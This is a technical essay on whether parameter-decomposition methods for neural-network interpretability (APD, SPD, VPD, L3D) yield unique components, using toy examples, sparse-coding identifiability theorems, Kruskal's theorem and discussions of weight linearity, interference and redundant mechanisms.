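Suppose each input lies on one axis. An input along (1, 0) needs only one subcomponent if the other subcomponent's read vector is orthogonal to the input, so the other read vector must be a multiple of (0, 1). By the same argument, the first read vector must be a multiple of (1, 0). The two parts are then the matrix with rows (5, 0) and (0, 0) and the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (0, 5).

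The second row of the table also has a unique answer, although its parts aren't perpendicular. The part for inputs along (1, 0) has read vector (1, −1) and write vector (5, 0), and the part for inputs along (1, 1) has read vector (0, 1) and write vector (5, 5). The two parts sum to 5I. In two dimensions, only two input directions can be separated this way. With three equally common directions, for instance, each read vector can be perpendicular to only one of them.

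If inputs are spread over all directions, the chance that an input is exactly orthogonal to a given read vector is zero, so every input needs both subcomponents, whichever pair we choose. If we allow a small error, perpendicular pairs do slightly better than other pairs, but they still tie with one another. On an input of length 1, removing one part of a perpendicular pair changes the output by at most 5, while removing one part of the pair (1, −1) and (0, 1) can change it by as much as 7.1, so fewer inputs fall within the tolerance for that pair.

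The joint distribution of the two uniform sources in the last row does have preferred axes. Its excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) is −1.2 along each axis and −0.6 at 45 degrees, so ICA can find the sources. *PathFinder* (2026), a method for factorizing linked datasets, has a loss that doesn't change when both factors rotate together, so it also uses ICA, to choose the rotation that makes them least Gaussian.

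The same step could select read vectors for a layer, but it would assume independence, which the ablation requirement doesn't. Removing either part would still change the output on every input.

### A condition for a unique answer

The example suggests a general test. Take d independent read vectors, and let v be any mixture of two or more of them, meaning a weighted sum in which each has a nonzero weight. The decomposition has the lowest L0, and is essentially unique, exactly when

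f(v) > f(V_c)

for every such mixture v and every V_c in it. In words, mixing read vectors must always produce one that more inputs need.

The condition is necessary because if a mixture failed it, that mixture could replace one of its members. The new set would still be independent, and its L0 would be no higher than the original set's.

To see that it is sufficient, we can write the read vectors of any rival decomposition as VT, where T is an invertible matrix. Since the determinant of T is nonzero, at least one product in its expansion is nonzero. That product pairs each rival read vector with a different original vector that has nonzero weight in the rival vector. Each rival vector is therefore needed at least as often as its partner, and more often if it combines more than one original vector. So the rival decomposition has a higher L0 unless its read vectors are the original ones, reordered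 and rescaled.

VPD's frequency penalty doesn't change this result. It also rises with the number of inputs that need a subcomponent, so each rival's penalty is still at least as large as its partner's.

The test becomes simpler if the strengths of the active dictionary elements vary continuously. The members of a mixture then almost never cancel to zero, so an input needs the mixture whenever it needs any of its members. The decomposition is essentially unique if, for every pair of parts, each is needed by some inputs that don't need the other. The parts can still be correlated, and inputs can often need several of them at once.

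Suppose that one part is needed on all computer code and another only on Python. We can then add any multiple β of the Python part's read vector to that of the code part, and compensate in the write vectors:

U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ = U₁(V₁ + βV₂)ᵀ + (U₂ − βU₁)V₂ᵀ.

Every input needs the same number of parts as before. The Python part's read vector stays the same, but its write vector changes with β. We could therefore say when the network uses the Python part, but we would need another criterion to attribute a particular output direction to it.

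Any part that is always active has this freedom with respect to every other part of the same matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues report that VPD finds one such part, a key subcomponent in the second layer. VPD's losses also allow small errors and depend on later layers, so the freedom may not be exact in VPD, but sparsity alone can't remove it.

If W maps some directions to zero, it can have more parts than its rank. In the pentagon model, when one input is active at a time, an L0 of 1 requires exactly one subcomponent to read each input. Two inputs can share a subcomponent only if their columns of W are proportional, and no two of the pentagon's columns are. The split into five columns is therefore essentially unique.

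### How many inputs are enough

With a finite dataset, chance alignments between inputs can produce extra solutions. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (Cohen and Gillis, 2018) studies this problem when each input uses at most k of the d dictionary elements.

Their argument is geometric. The inputs that don't need part c all lie in the hyperplane orthogonal to V_c, which contains every dictionary element except d_c. Finding the dictionary is therefore equivalent to finding d hyperplanes such that every input lies on at least d − k of them. Cohen and Gillis prove that the dictionary is essentially unique if each hyperplane contains at least

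⌊d(d − 2)/(d − k)⌋ + 1

inputs, any d − 1 of which are linearly independent. The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down.

For ten elements with up to five active, this means 17 inputs on each hyperplane. Since each input can lie on five hyperplanes, the total must be at least 34, but it can be far below the 317,520 samples in Hillar and Sommer's general construction. When k is 1, one input along each element is enough, as in the first row of the table above.

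The theorem is less useful for very sparse inputs in many dimensions. With d = 768 and k = 10, it requires 777 inputs on each hyperplane, all of which avoid one dictionary element. Each other element appears in only about ten of these inputs on average, so at least 767 of them must also avoid some second element. Those 767 inputs lie in a space of 766 dimensions and can't be linearly independent, so no dataset satisfies the theorem's conditions. The dictionary can still be unique, because random-support results such as those of Spielman and colleagues apply to very sparse codes.

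Limiting each input to k parts is also a different requirement from keeping the average number of parts per input low. Cohen and Gillis construct nine inputs in three dimensions that have exactly two dictionaries with k = 2, which disproves an earlier published uniqueness theorem. Each dictionary corresponds to three planes, each containing three of the inputs.

If no three of the six planes share a line, and every other plane contains at most two of the inputs, then any three of the six planes give an average L0 of 2. In 18 of these 20 choices, some inputs need all three parts. A hard limit of two parts per input excludes those 18, but SPD and VPD penalize the average, which is the same for all 20.

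*Local identifiability of l1-minimization dictionary learning* (2015) also deals with complete dictionaries, but uses a penalty instead of a limit. The penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the code entries, whereas causal importance counts all nonzero entries equally, whatever their size. The paper also establishes only local identifiability, so a distant dictionary could do equally well.

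### Parts that always activate together

When two or more parts are needed on exactly the same inputs, the condition f(v) > f(V_c) fails in both directions. If the strengths of k such parts vary continuously, almost every way of mixing their read vectors leaves all the importances unchanged, and the write vectors can compensate. So k(k − 1) numbers remain free, as in an ordinary rank-k matrix factorization.

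The group as a whole can still be unique. If no group's inputs include all of another's, a read vector that mixes parts from different groups is needed more often than the parts it contains, so every optimal read vector belongs to a single group. This fixes the space spanned by each group's read vectors and the sum of the group's parts, so the decomposition is unique up to blocks. Under the weaker arrangement in the Python example, even the sums aren't fixed, because β moves terms from one part to the other.

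Bushnaq and colleagues used SPD to divide the output matrix into 50 subcomponents. If all 50 are needed on exactly the same inputs, 2,450 numbers remain free.

### The stack of masked matrices

Tensor theory seems to offer a shortcut. For each input x, let g(x) be the list of importances, and remove every part that x doesn't need. This leaves the matrix

W(x) = U diag(g(x)) Vᵀ.

Stacking these matrices over many inputs gives a three-way tensor with entries

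T_ijx = U_i1 V_j1 g₁(x) + U_i2 V_j2 g₂(x) + … + U_iC V_jC g_C(x).

This is a CP decomposition whose third factor matrix, G, holds the importances. Kruskal's theorem guarantees that the decomposition is essentially unique if the Kruskal ranks of U, V and G add up to at least 2C + 2. The table gives the largest possible sum for each type of matrix in the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed with VPD.

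| Matrix | Outputs × inputs | Subcomponents C | Largest possible sum | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP up-projection | 3072 × 768 | 3072 | 3072 + 768 + 3072 = 6912 | 6146 |
| MLP down-projection | 768 × 3072 | 3584 | 768 + 3072 + 3584 = 7424 | 7170 |
| Query or key | 768 × 768 | 512 | 512 + 512 + 512 = 1536 | 1026 |
| Value or output | 768 × 768 | 1024 | 768 + 768 + 1024 = 2560 | 2050 |

All the sizes are large enough, but this shows only that the bound can be met. About three quarters of the 38,912 subcomponents are essentially never important. Each of these gives G a column that is zero or nearly zero, and a zero column reduces the Kruskal rank to 0. We can leave these subcomponents out and apply the theorem to the rest. But if two of the remaining subcomponents are important on the same inputs, with importances of 0 or 1, their columns in G are identical. The Kruskal rank of G is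 then 1, and the pair forms a block.

A more serious problem is that Kruskal's theorem recovers U, V and G from a given tensor T, but here we don't observe T but compute it from U, V and G. A different decomposition of the layer produces a different tensor, which may also have a unique CP decomposition.

*From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs* (2026) studies decision problems with hidden states. It applies a robust form of the theorem to factors made of probabilities, and the likelihood of the observations constrains those probabilities. A masked weight matrix has no such link to data, because the network supplies only W and the outputs.

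The two-dimensional layer W = 5I is enough to show the gap. Let half the inputs lie along (1, 0) and spread the other half over all directions. One part is then always needed, and the other is needed on half the inputs. For any number β, we can write

- the first part as the matrix with rows (5, 5β) and (0, 0);
- the second part as the matrix with rows (0, −5β) and (0, 5).

The parts add up to 5I, and the average L0 is 1.5 for every β, which is the minimum. The stack has two distinct slices, the first part alone and 5I. All three factor matrices have Kruskal rank 2, so the sum is 6, exactly what the theorem requires. Each value of β therefore gives a tensor with a unique CP decomposition, but the tensors differ, and nothing in the weights or outputs gives a reason to choose one over another.

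This is because an output constrains a slice only along the direction of the input a. The slice must satisfy W(x)a = Wa, and the first slice does so for inputs along (1, 0) whatever the value of β. For the up-projection, one input gives 3,072 equations for a slice with 2,359,296 entries. Sharing parts across slices adds constraints, but the example still has a continuous family of solutions.

### What a later nonlinearity changes

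In a real network, only the final output has to stay the same; the outputs of individual layers can change. Bushnaq and colleagues describe two ways weights can go unused on an input. The weights may act only on directions orthogonal to the activation, as in the linear case, or they may feed ReLU neurons that stay inactive.

If a ReLU follows the layer and the network uses every neuron's value, a part's importance also depends on the write vectors. An unneeded part must still contribute nothing to an active neuron i, so either V_c · a or the i-th entry of U_c must be zero. It may contribute to a silent neuron, as long as no combination of ablations raises that neuron's input above zero.

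This can remove a tie. Take W = 5I again, with inputs spread evenly over all directions, and add a ReLU to each of the two outputs. The table counts the parts with nonzero importance.

| Input | Parts along the axes | Parts at 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Both entries positive (a quarter of inputs) | 2 | 2 |
| One positive, one negative (half) | 1 | 2 |
| Both negative (a quarter) | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1.75 |

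Both choices had an L0 of 2 without the ReLU, but with it the axes are the only best choice. An input that activates only the first neuron needs every part that writes to that neuron. One part is enough only if it reads along (1, 0) and no other part writes to the neuron. The same holds for the second neuron and (0, 1).

The up-projection can therefore have more than the 768 parts of the linear case. Its 3,072 subcomponents would be enough to give each neuron its own. However, the decomposed model uses GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU whose output is close to but not exactly zero for strongly negative inputs, so an inactive neuron's part is unnecessary only to within a tolerance.

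A nonlinearity can also make several splits equally good. The 8×8 ping-pong matrix can be split equally well into columns, rows or single entries only because of the bias in the next layer. For the linear layer alone, if all 64 entries are nonzero and the columns are independent, the split into columns is the only best one. Splitting into rows or single entries would need eight parts per input instead of one.

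## When the weights do not divide cleanly

Without weight linearity, a network may have no valid decomposition, unique or not. Stefan Heimersheim, one of the researchers who introduced APD, doubts that weight linearity holds in general and has a small example in which it seems to fail.

### Three features in two dimensions

Take the matrix W = 5I again, this time in a network that represents three features in two dimensions. Their directions are 120 degrees apart:

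v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

W multiplies each feature by 5, so the natural split is into the rank-one parts 5v₁v₁ᵀ, 5v₂v₂ᵀ and 5v₃v₃ᵀ, one per feature. Each part alone gives the right output for its own feature, but the three add up to 7.5I, while W is 5I.

If we shrink each part by a third, they add up to 5I. But the first part then maps v₁ to (10/3)v₁ instead of 5v₁. The other two parts supply the remaining (5/3)v₁, because their directions are not orthogonal to v₁, so no part can be ablated on any input.

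Another option is to keep the full-size parts and add a filler of −2.5I. The sum is then correct, and one part again suffices for each feature. This is another form of the lookup-table trick, and *Making Sense of Parameter Space Decomposition*, a 2025 explainer, describes a version with many parts arranged in a circle. Partial ablation exposes the trick, because removing the other two parts but keeping the filler halves the output on v₁.

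If the output of W must stay exactly the same, the best decomposition has two parts. Suppose that one feature is active at a time and all three are equally common. A read vector can be orthogonal to only one of the three directions, so each part is needed on at least two thirds of the inputs. Two parts therefore give an average L0 of at least 4/3, and a third part would raise it to 2 or more. One split that reaches the minimum is

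- the matrix with rows (5, 2.89) and (0, 0), which writes along v₁;
- the matrix with rows (0, −2.89) and (0, 5), which writes along v₂.

Feature 1 needs only the first part, and feature 2 needs only the second. Feature 3 needs both, because v₃ = −v₁ − v₂. This split treats features 1 and 2 as basic and feature 3 as a combination of them. Two other splits each treat a different pair as basic, and all three splits are equally good. Every optimal split treats one feature differently from the other two, although nothing in W distinguishes them.

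### One component or two

The tie disappears when the features are not equally common. A split that combines feature 3 from the other two has an L0 of 1 plus the fraction of inputs with feature 3, so L0 is lowest when the combined feature is the rarest. With frequencies of 50%, 30% and 20%, the three splits have L0s of 1.5, 1.3 and 1.2, and the split with 1.2 is the unique best. A slightly different dataset, in which feature 2 is the rarest, gives a different unique answer for the same weights. If at least two features are always active, with continuously varying strengths, almost every input needs both parts whatever the split, so the matrix is a block that can be divided in any way.

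Heimersheim thinks the matrix should count as a single component, as it would under APD, but that result depends on α, the weight APD's description length gives to each unit of rank. The whole matrix has a description length of log₂C + 2α on every input, and a two-part split averages 4/3 · (log₂C + α). The single component has the shorter description if α is below half of log₂C.

The case for a single component grows stronger as more features share the plane. The table assumes n equally common features, one active at a time, with no two on the same line.

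| Features n | Lowest average L0 with rank-one parts | Tied splits | One component is cheaper if α is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.33 | 3 | 0.5 log₂C |
| 5 | 1.60 | 10 | 1.5 log₂C |
| 100 | 1.98 | 4,950 | 49 log₂C |

With 100 features, describing a matrix of four numbers using 100 parts would make no sense, and even the best split into two parts saves almost nothing.

The toy model with an identity matrix between its two halves is a trained version of the five-feature case. Vigouroux and Sharkey report that decomposing it on all its inputs gives two parts that are both always active, an L0 of 2. A split with an L0 of 1.6 on single-feature inputs exists, so training presumably stopped short of the exact minimum. When they decomposed the model with only one feature in the data of interest, the method returned a single part, which maps that feature's direction to itself. With three features,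 it recovered the whole rank-two matrix.

Whether the weights divide cleanly also depends on what follows the matrix. Suppose we replace 5I with the matrix whose rows are v₁, v₂ and v₃, followed by a ReLU. The matrix maps v₁ to (1, −0.5, −0.5), which the ReLU turns into (1, 0, 0). Each row can be its own part, because the two unneeded rows contribute only negative values, which the ReLU sets to zero. The same three features now divide cleanly, with an L0 of 1. *Making Sense of Parameter Space Decomposition* states the general condition that either the features must be close enough to orthogonal or something downstream must remove the interference between them.

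### Do mechanisms add up?

Weight linearity holds in some of the examples that APD and SPD were tested on, but Heimersheim finds those examples unconvincing because each weight in them belongs to exactly one component. The harder case is a neuron that several mechanisms share.

Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x + y − 1), where x and y come from different mechanisms. If x = 0.6 and y = 0.7, the neuron outputs 0.3, but removing either input reduces the output to 0. Each input shifts the threshold for the other, so neither mechanism has an effect independent of the other. Heimersheim's intuition is that weights would have to be quite special to avoid this dependence.

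The shared threshold is a problem even if x and y never occur together. Each mechanism then needs a weight of 1 on its own input and a bias of −1. The two biases add up to −2, but the network's bias is −1. We can fix the sum by making the bias a separate third part, but then every input that uses the neuron needs two parts instead of one.

Lucius Bushnaq, a co-author of all three methods, has suggested to Heimersheim a weaker condition, also called mechanistic faithfulness. For every set of mechanisms, there must be a setting of the weights that runs only those mechanisms. Three mechanisms A, B and C require seven such settings, from θ_ABC down to θ_A, θ_B and θ_C. Weight linearity also requires these settings to add up, so that θ_ABC = θ_A + θ_B + θ_C.

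The neuron with x and y meets the weaker condition when the two never occur together, because we can delete either input weight and keep the bias. The three features in the plane don't meet it, because any matrix that multiplies v₁ and v₂ by 5 must also multiply v₃ by 5, so no setting of the weights removes feature 3 alone. That supports Heimersheim's view that the matrix holds one mechanism, whether or not we require mechanisms to add up to the original weights.

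Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, also doubt that circuits' weights always add up to the network's weights. They consider two features that must each be doubled and that share a single dimension, one as positive values and the other as negative. A single weight of 2 doubles both. Two separate circuits would each need a weight of 2, which would add up to 4, but the network's weight is only 2. They suggest that weights may sometimes combine more like a pointwise maximum than a sum. In the neuron with the shared threshold, taking the entry with the larger absolute value at each position gives the right weights. Olah and colleagues accept that the doubling weight could be called a single component, but they find this less natural when features overlap at other angles, because the circuits then share only some of their weights.

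The best evidence for weight linearity comes from networks built by hand. Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025), in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, fit T small circuits, each d neurons wide, into one network of width D that has fewer than Td neurons per layer. They copy each circuit neuron onto several network neurons and arrange the copies so that two circuits overlap as little as possible. From the second layer on, the weight matrix is literally a sum with one term per circuit:

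W = E₁w₁U₁ + … + E_T w_T U_T,

where w_t holds the circuit's own weights, U_t reads its neurons out of the network and E_t writes them back.

If z circuits run on an input, the typical error stays small as long as √(zT) · d/D is small. For example, with D = 1,000, d = 10, z = 4 and T = 250, it is about 0.32, even though the circuits together have 2,500 neurons per layer. The total T appears in the formula because a circuit's weights stay in the network even when it is not in use. The construction assumes that small disturbances do not affect unused circuits. It proves that networks can compute in superposition with weights that are the sum of the circuits' weights, but training may find other solutions.

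Testing this on trained networks has been difficult. A model by Braun and colleagues, with 50 neurons for 100 features, seemed suitable, but Bhagat and colleagues, in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026), traced its performance to a connection that mixes the inputs into the targets. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), removed that connection and trained the network to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs. With the usual squared error, the network learned half of the features perfectly and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, it learned all 100 about equally well. Each feature uses 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron contributes to 10 to 12 features.

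This network's first matrix has one column per input, and a column has no effect when its input is zero, so the matrix splits into 100 parts. The second matrix is harder to split. It receives 100 activation patterns in 50 dimensions, with no nonlinearity after it, and has the same problem as the three features in the plane. A part that serves only one feature would need a read vector orthogonal to the patterns of the other 99, but if those patterns span all 50 dimensions, no nonzero vector is orthogonal to them all. Splitting by neuron is exact, but a single positive input then uses 5 to 7 parts.

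Heimersheim's threshold effect also occurs here. A feature's weight to each of its neurons is about 0.34. If two features share a neuron and have values of 0.5 and −0.5, the neuron receives 0.17 − 0.17 = 0 and does not activate. The negative feature's correct output is 0, and ablating it hardly matters when it occurs alone, but in this combination ablating it changes the output for the other feature. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to use the network as a test case with a known answer for parameter decomposition.

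### Interference and the strength of the adversary

Where circuits overlap, unused ones add some noise to the output. Suppose 10,000 unused circuits each add 0.001 or −0.001 to an output, with random signs. Together they typically shift it by about 0.1, and masking them at random changes the output by only about 0.06. An unrestricted adversary, meaning a search for the most damaging masks on each input, can remove every negative contribution and keep every positive one, which shifts the output by about 5.

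Bushnaq and colleagues regard such a decomposition as valid and consider complete robustness too strict a requirement. But the adversary uses the same method against a wrong decomposition with cancelling pairs hidden among its unneeded parts. The two cases can look identical on one input, but they differ across inputs because a hidden pair cancels repeatedly, while random noise changes sign. This is why VPD's adversary has to reuse its masks. If it must use the same masks on 100 inputs with independent noise, the typical error it can cause in this example falls from 5 to roughly 0.5.

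That is still several times the ordinary noise, so someone has to decide how much error to accept. Bushnaq and colleagues have no fully satisfying rule, but they suggest considering which ablations a researcher would realistically perform, and on what data. For instance, a researcher who wanted to erase a model's knowledge of biology would remove the parts used in biology texts. That set of ablations is unlikely to match the noise on some unrelated input, and if it did, the damage would be limited to that input. They also concede that the unused circuits do contribute slightly to the computation, so a description without them is only mostly faithful.

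The tolerance can change the parts themselves, as well as how many count as needed. In the example with three features, the shrunken parts add up to 5I. If we keep the part for the active feature and ablate any combination of the other two, the error is at most 5/3, a third of the correct output. If we accept an error of that size, we can use the three natural parts with an L0 of 1, which is below the exact minimum of 4/3. Requiring exactness instead gives two parts and a tie for the minimum. A third is a large error, but features can overlap much less in higher dimensions, and the same trade-off then arises at smaller tolerances.

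Bushnaq and colleagues propose replacing each subcomponent's yes-or-no importance with a cutoff, the level of accuracy above which the subcomponent is needed. A single decomposition could then give both short, rough descriptions and long, exact ones. This would show how the description depends on the error tolerated, but the subcomponents would still come from one training run with a particular weighting of the losses.

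In one definition from Olah and colleagues, a connection between two features is interference if removing it doesn't make the network perform worse at its task. This separates useful connections from noise in principle, but it requires testing every pair of features, which is impractical in a large model. The size of a connection can't replace this test, because useful and useless connections overlapped in size in their more realistic toy model.

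### When either of two mechanisms would do

Redundancy makes the decomposition ambiguous even without interference. If mechanism A or B alone produces the correct output, as when the output is capped at 1, minimality favors dropping one but doesn't determine which. The choice can then depend on the random initialization. If the dropped mechanism is never needed on any other input, the division of its weights is undetermined.

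A redundant mechanism that the decomposition omits is still in the network, so someone who ablates mechanism A to delete a fact might find that an omitted mechanism B still supplies it. Vigouroux and Sharkey expect this problem where several mechanisms feed a saturated softmax, because once one mechanism has pushed a probability close to 1, the others add almost nothing.

The risk may be greater in their method, targeted parameter decomposition, which decomposes only the mechanisms used on a chosen set of target inputs and leaves the rest of each matrix in a remainder Δ. On target inputs, an adversary ablates Δ, so the subcomponents have to reproduce the output without it. On ordinary text, Δ stays intact, and the importance penalty discourages subcomponents from being active. A mechanism that is redundant on the target inputs therefore ends up in Δ, where nobody will examine it.

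To look for such omissions, Vigouroux and Sharkey ablated each subcomponent once in the full model and once in a reduced model containing only the active subcomponents. If a subcomponent has a hidden duplicate, ablating it should barely affect the full model but degrade the reduced one. They flagged subcomponents whose removal raised the KL divergence by less than 0.1 in the full model and by more than 0.2 in the reduced one.

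The researchers checked the test on a small transformer with two attention layers, trained to copy a number. To make the model redundant, they randomly switched off one layer or the other during training, so each learned the whole task. The test flagged many of this model's attention subcomponents, which means the decomposition had missed their duplicates. In the 12-block language model, a targeted decomposition on the two Python prompts that import numpy and pandas seemed to capture everything relevant. A decomposition of a 4-block model on CSS code showed preliminary signs of missing duplicates.

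The test can find a duplicate only if the duplicate compensates almost completely for the ablation. Otherwise the ablation also disrupts the full model, and the two numbers are no longer comparable. Only a small fraction of subcomponents meet this condition, so the clean result on the Python prompts is weak evidence that nothing is missing. The concern also applies to full decompositions, which use the same minimality requirement.

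Targeted decomposition can also merge mechanisms that a broader dataset would separate. If two subcomponents of a matrix each respond with constant strength on all the target inputs, their outputs always add up to the same vector, so one rank-one part can produce it. Decomposing the 4-block model on the two Python prompts gave 77 subcomponents, while the same prompts activate at least 1,708 in the model's full decomposition. Vigouroux and Sharkey attribute the difference to this merging and advise choosing target data that separates the mechanisms of interest.

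## Networks and methods to which the theorems apply directly

The theorems apply directly to fixed arrays that come straight from the network, such as the gradient of a loss on each input, the Jacobian at each input, or, in some architectures, layer weights that already form a three-way tensor. But the parts they show to be unique are often just the network's hidden neurons, which anyone can read directly from the weights. Kruskal's theorem does not settle uniqueness for SPD or VPD, because their stack of masked matrices comes from the decomposition and not from the network.

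### Decomposing gradients with L3D

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, look for directions in parameter space that strongly affect the output on some inputs and barely affect it on others. Their method, L3D, decomposes gradients instead of weights. For input x_i it uses

g_i = ∇_θ D(f(x_i; θ), y_r),

where D measures the difference between two outputs and y_r is a reference output. The gradient shows how small changes to the weights would move the output toward the reference or away from it. The reference is the network's own output on another input, drawn at random. Chrisman and colleagues also considered a uniform output, which would favour directions that affect unusually high or low values, and the average output, which might not resemble any real output.

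L3D trains two matrices, V_in and V_out, by repeating five steps on each batch of inputs.

1. Draw a reference for every input and compute the gradients.
2. Multiply each gradient by V_in, which gives one number per subnetwork.
3. Keep the largest 10% of these numbers across the whole batch, by absolute value, and set the others to zero.
4. Multiply the result by V_out to reconstruct the gradients.
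5. Adjust both matrices to reduce the reconstruction error relative to the size of the gradients, and rescale every column of V_out to length 1.

In L3D, the columns of V_out are the subnetworks. Each has one entry per weight, like a parameter component in APD, but the subnetworks don't have to add up to θ. This means that L3D doesn't need weight linearity, but also that it doesn't split the weights into subnetworks.

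Chrisman and colleagues tested it on four toy models.

| Toy model | Subnetworks | Reconstruction error | What L3D found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five features stored in two dimensions | 5 of rank one | 19% | One subnetwork per feature |
| Ten outputs, each a weighted sum of ten inputs | 10 of rank one | 6.4% | One per input |
| Thirty inputs in six groups of five, each group always active together | 8 of rank three | – | One per group, two unused |
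| The squares of five inputs, computed with four hidden layers | 5 of rank two | 32% | One per input |

In the second model, the weights of the sums recovered from the subnetworks closely matched the true ones (r² = 0.92). The error in the last model is probably high because keeping 10% of the numbers, with only five subnetworks, leaves an average of half a subnetwork per input.

L3D has also been run on an attention block of a small language model trained on children's stories. With 100 subnetworks, the error was 40%, though most subnetworks seemed to respond to something recognizable, such as the phrase "Once upon" or the word after "Thank". On a block of an image classifier, the error was 23%, and 40% of the subnetworks were never active.

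### What L3D needs for a unique answer

L3D is a form of sparse coding, with V_out as the dictionary. The sparse-coding theorems would guarantee that its subnetworks are unique if each gradient were an exact sum of a few subnetworks, small sets of subnetworks were linearly independent, and the data covered enough combinations of subnetworks.

The five-feature model meets these conditions when one feature is active at a time. Let e_j be the hidden direction that encodes feature j, and d_j the decoder weights that produce output j. Suppose only feature 1 is active and the ReLU sets the other outputs to zero. Leaving the biases aside, only the weights in e_1 and d_1 then have a nonzero gradient. This gradient is a fixed vector, with d_1 in the encoder's position and e_1 in the decoder's, multiplied by a number that depends on the input, so all the gradients for feature 1 lie on one line. The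 lines for different features involve different weights, so they are perpendicular, even though the features share a plane. Sparse coding with one active element then fixes the five subnetworks except for their order and sign. Chrisman and colleagues note that L3D is equally likely to return a direction or its negative.

This also shows that a subnetwork is not a piece of the weights, since its encoder and decoder directions are swapped. When the decoder is the transpose of the encoder, the two directions are the same, so the subnetwork looks like the original weights, but in other networks it may not.

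When features 1 and 2 are both active, the gradient for the decoder weights of output 1 is proportional to x₁e₁ + x₂e₂. The term in e₂ describes a possible connection from feature 2 to output 1, and it belongs to neither subnetwork. The gradient is therefore not an exact sum of two subnetworks, which violates the first condition. Chrisman and colleagues attribute the 19% error to inputs with several active features.

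For the language model, covering every combination is infeasible, because there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 active subnetworks from 100. But each subnetwork has far more entries than there are subnetworks, so the 100 columns of V_out can easily be linearly independent. The problem then reduces to one with a square dictionary, for which the theorem of Spielman and colleagues needs only about n log n samples if the subnetworks activate independently. The number of samples is therefore probably not the main obstacle. The theorem also assumes an exact fit, but the fit here has an error of 40%, and real circuits are unlikely to activate independently.

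In the model with groups of five inputs, the circuits should have rank five, but rank-one subnetworks fitted the gradients almost as well as rank-five ones. A likely reason is that the gradient on one input with respect to one weight matrix is an outer product, which has rank one whatever the circuit's rank. The rank of an L3D subnetwork is therefore weak evidence about the rank of a mechanism.

L3D stores each weight matrix of a subnetwork in Tucker form, as AGBᵀ, where G is a small core matrix. As in any Tucker decomposition, the core can absorb a change of basis on either side. The cores in the attention block are 25×25, so the two changes of basis leave 1,250 free numbers per matrix. The subnetwork as a whole stays the same under these changes, but the individual columns of A and B have no meaning of their own.

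Because L3D uses gradients, it has the same weakness as APD where a function is saturated. Chrisman and colleagues checked the directions by moving the weights along them. In the model that computes squares, moving the weights along one subnetwork's direction mainly changed the output for that subnetwork's input, and only large moves noticeably changed the other outputs.

### The Jacobians of one hidden layer

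A network with one hidden layer of R neurons computes

f(x) = u₁φ(v₁·x + b₁) + … + u_R φ(v_R·x + b_R),

where v_r holds the incoming weights of neuron r, u_r its outgoing weights, b_r its bias, and φ is the activation function. By the chain rule, its Jacobian at x is

J(x) = φ′(v₁·x + b₁) u₁v₁ᵀ + … + φ′(v_R·x + b_R) u_R v_Rᵀ.

At every input x, the Jacobian J(x) is a sum of the same R rank-one matrices, weighted by the slopes φ′ at that input. Stacking the Jacobians over many inputs therefore gives a tensor with a CP decomposition whose three factor matrices contain the write vectors, the read vectors and the slopes. We can observe every entry of J(x), whereas the outputs constrain the masked matrices of VPD in only one direction per input.

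In *Tensor-based framework for training flexible neural networks*, Zniyed, Usevich and colleagues (2021) applied this method to a sigmoid network that classifies handwritten digits. They stacked the Jacobians at 500 inputs into a 10 × 784 × 500 tensor and decomposed it into 300 terms. The Kruskal ranks can sum to at most 10 + 300 + 300 = 610, just above the 602 that Kruskal's theorem requires. The recovered slopes of one neuron, plotted against v_r·x, followed the derivative of the sigmoid, although the decomposition used no information about the activation function.

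Their method compresses trained networks by replacing several layers with one layer of flexible neurons. They warn that the plain decomposition fails to find meaningful activation functions when it isn't unique or when there is noise. To address this, they require each neuron's slopes to be a function of v_r·x built from a chosen set of basis functions. With polynomial activations, this constraint can make the decomposition unique even when the tensor alone does not.

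When the decomposition is unique, each of its terms is one hidden neuron. This is useful only to someone who can query the network but can't see its weights.

The terms of a unique decomposition also aren't necessarily mechanisms. The previous section described a network that computes the ReLU of each of 100 inputs with 50 neurons. If its read vectors are linearly independent, its write vectors are too, and no two neurons are active for exactly the same inputs, the Jacobian stack has a unique decomposition into 50 terms. But these terms can't be grouped into the network's 100 tasks, because every neuron contributes to several tasks.

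The Jacobians can contain less information than the weights. The slope of a ReLU is 0 or 1, so two ReLU neurons that switch on for the same inputs have identical columns in the third factor matrix. The stack of Jacobians then determines only the sum of the two neurons' terms, although each term can be read from the weights.

With a single output, each Jacobian is one row, so stacking the Jacobians gives an ordinary matrix, whose factorization has the usual rotation ambiguity. *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* describes a way to avoid this ambiguity for smooth activation functions. The third derivative of the output at a single input is already a three-way tensor, with v_r as the vector for all three indices of term r. The ReLU has no useful third derivative, so the method doesn't apply to it directly.

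With two hidden layers, the Jacobian becomes

J(x) = A₃ D₂(x) A₂ D₁(x) A₁,

where D₁ and D₂ hold the slopes of the two layers. This is the model between CP and Tucker that Harshman and Lundy studied, with A₂ as the interaction matrix. Their theorem requires the two hidden layers to have the same width and A₂ to have no zero entries, which a sparsely connected network would violate. When uniqueness does hold, the recovered axes are again the neurons of the two layers.

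### Bilinear layers

In a bilinear layer, each hidden neuron multiplies two dot products instead of applying a nonlinear function to one. With read vectors l_h and r_h and write vector d_h, the output is

y = d₁(l₁·x)(r₁·x) + … + d_R(l_R·x)(r_R·x).

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, report that such layers perform almost as well as the gated layers in competitive language models. The weights form a three-way tensor,

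B_kij = Σ_h d_kh l_ih r_jh,

with one index for the output and two for the input. The third index that a single weight matrix lacks is therefore built into the layer, and we can look for unique parts without any data.

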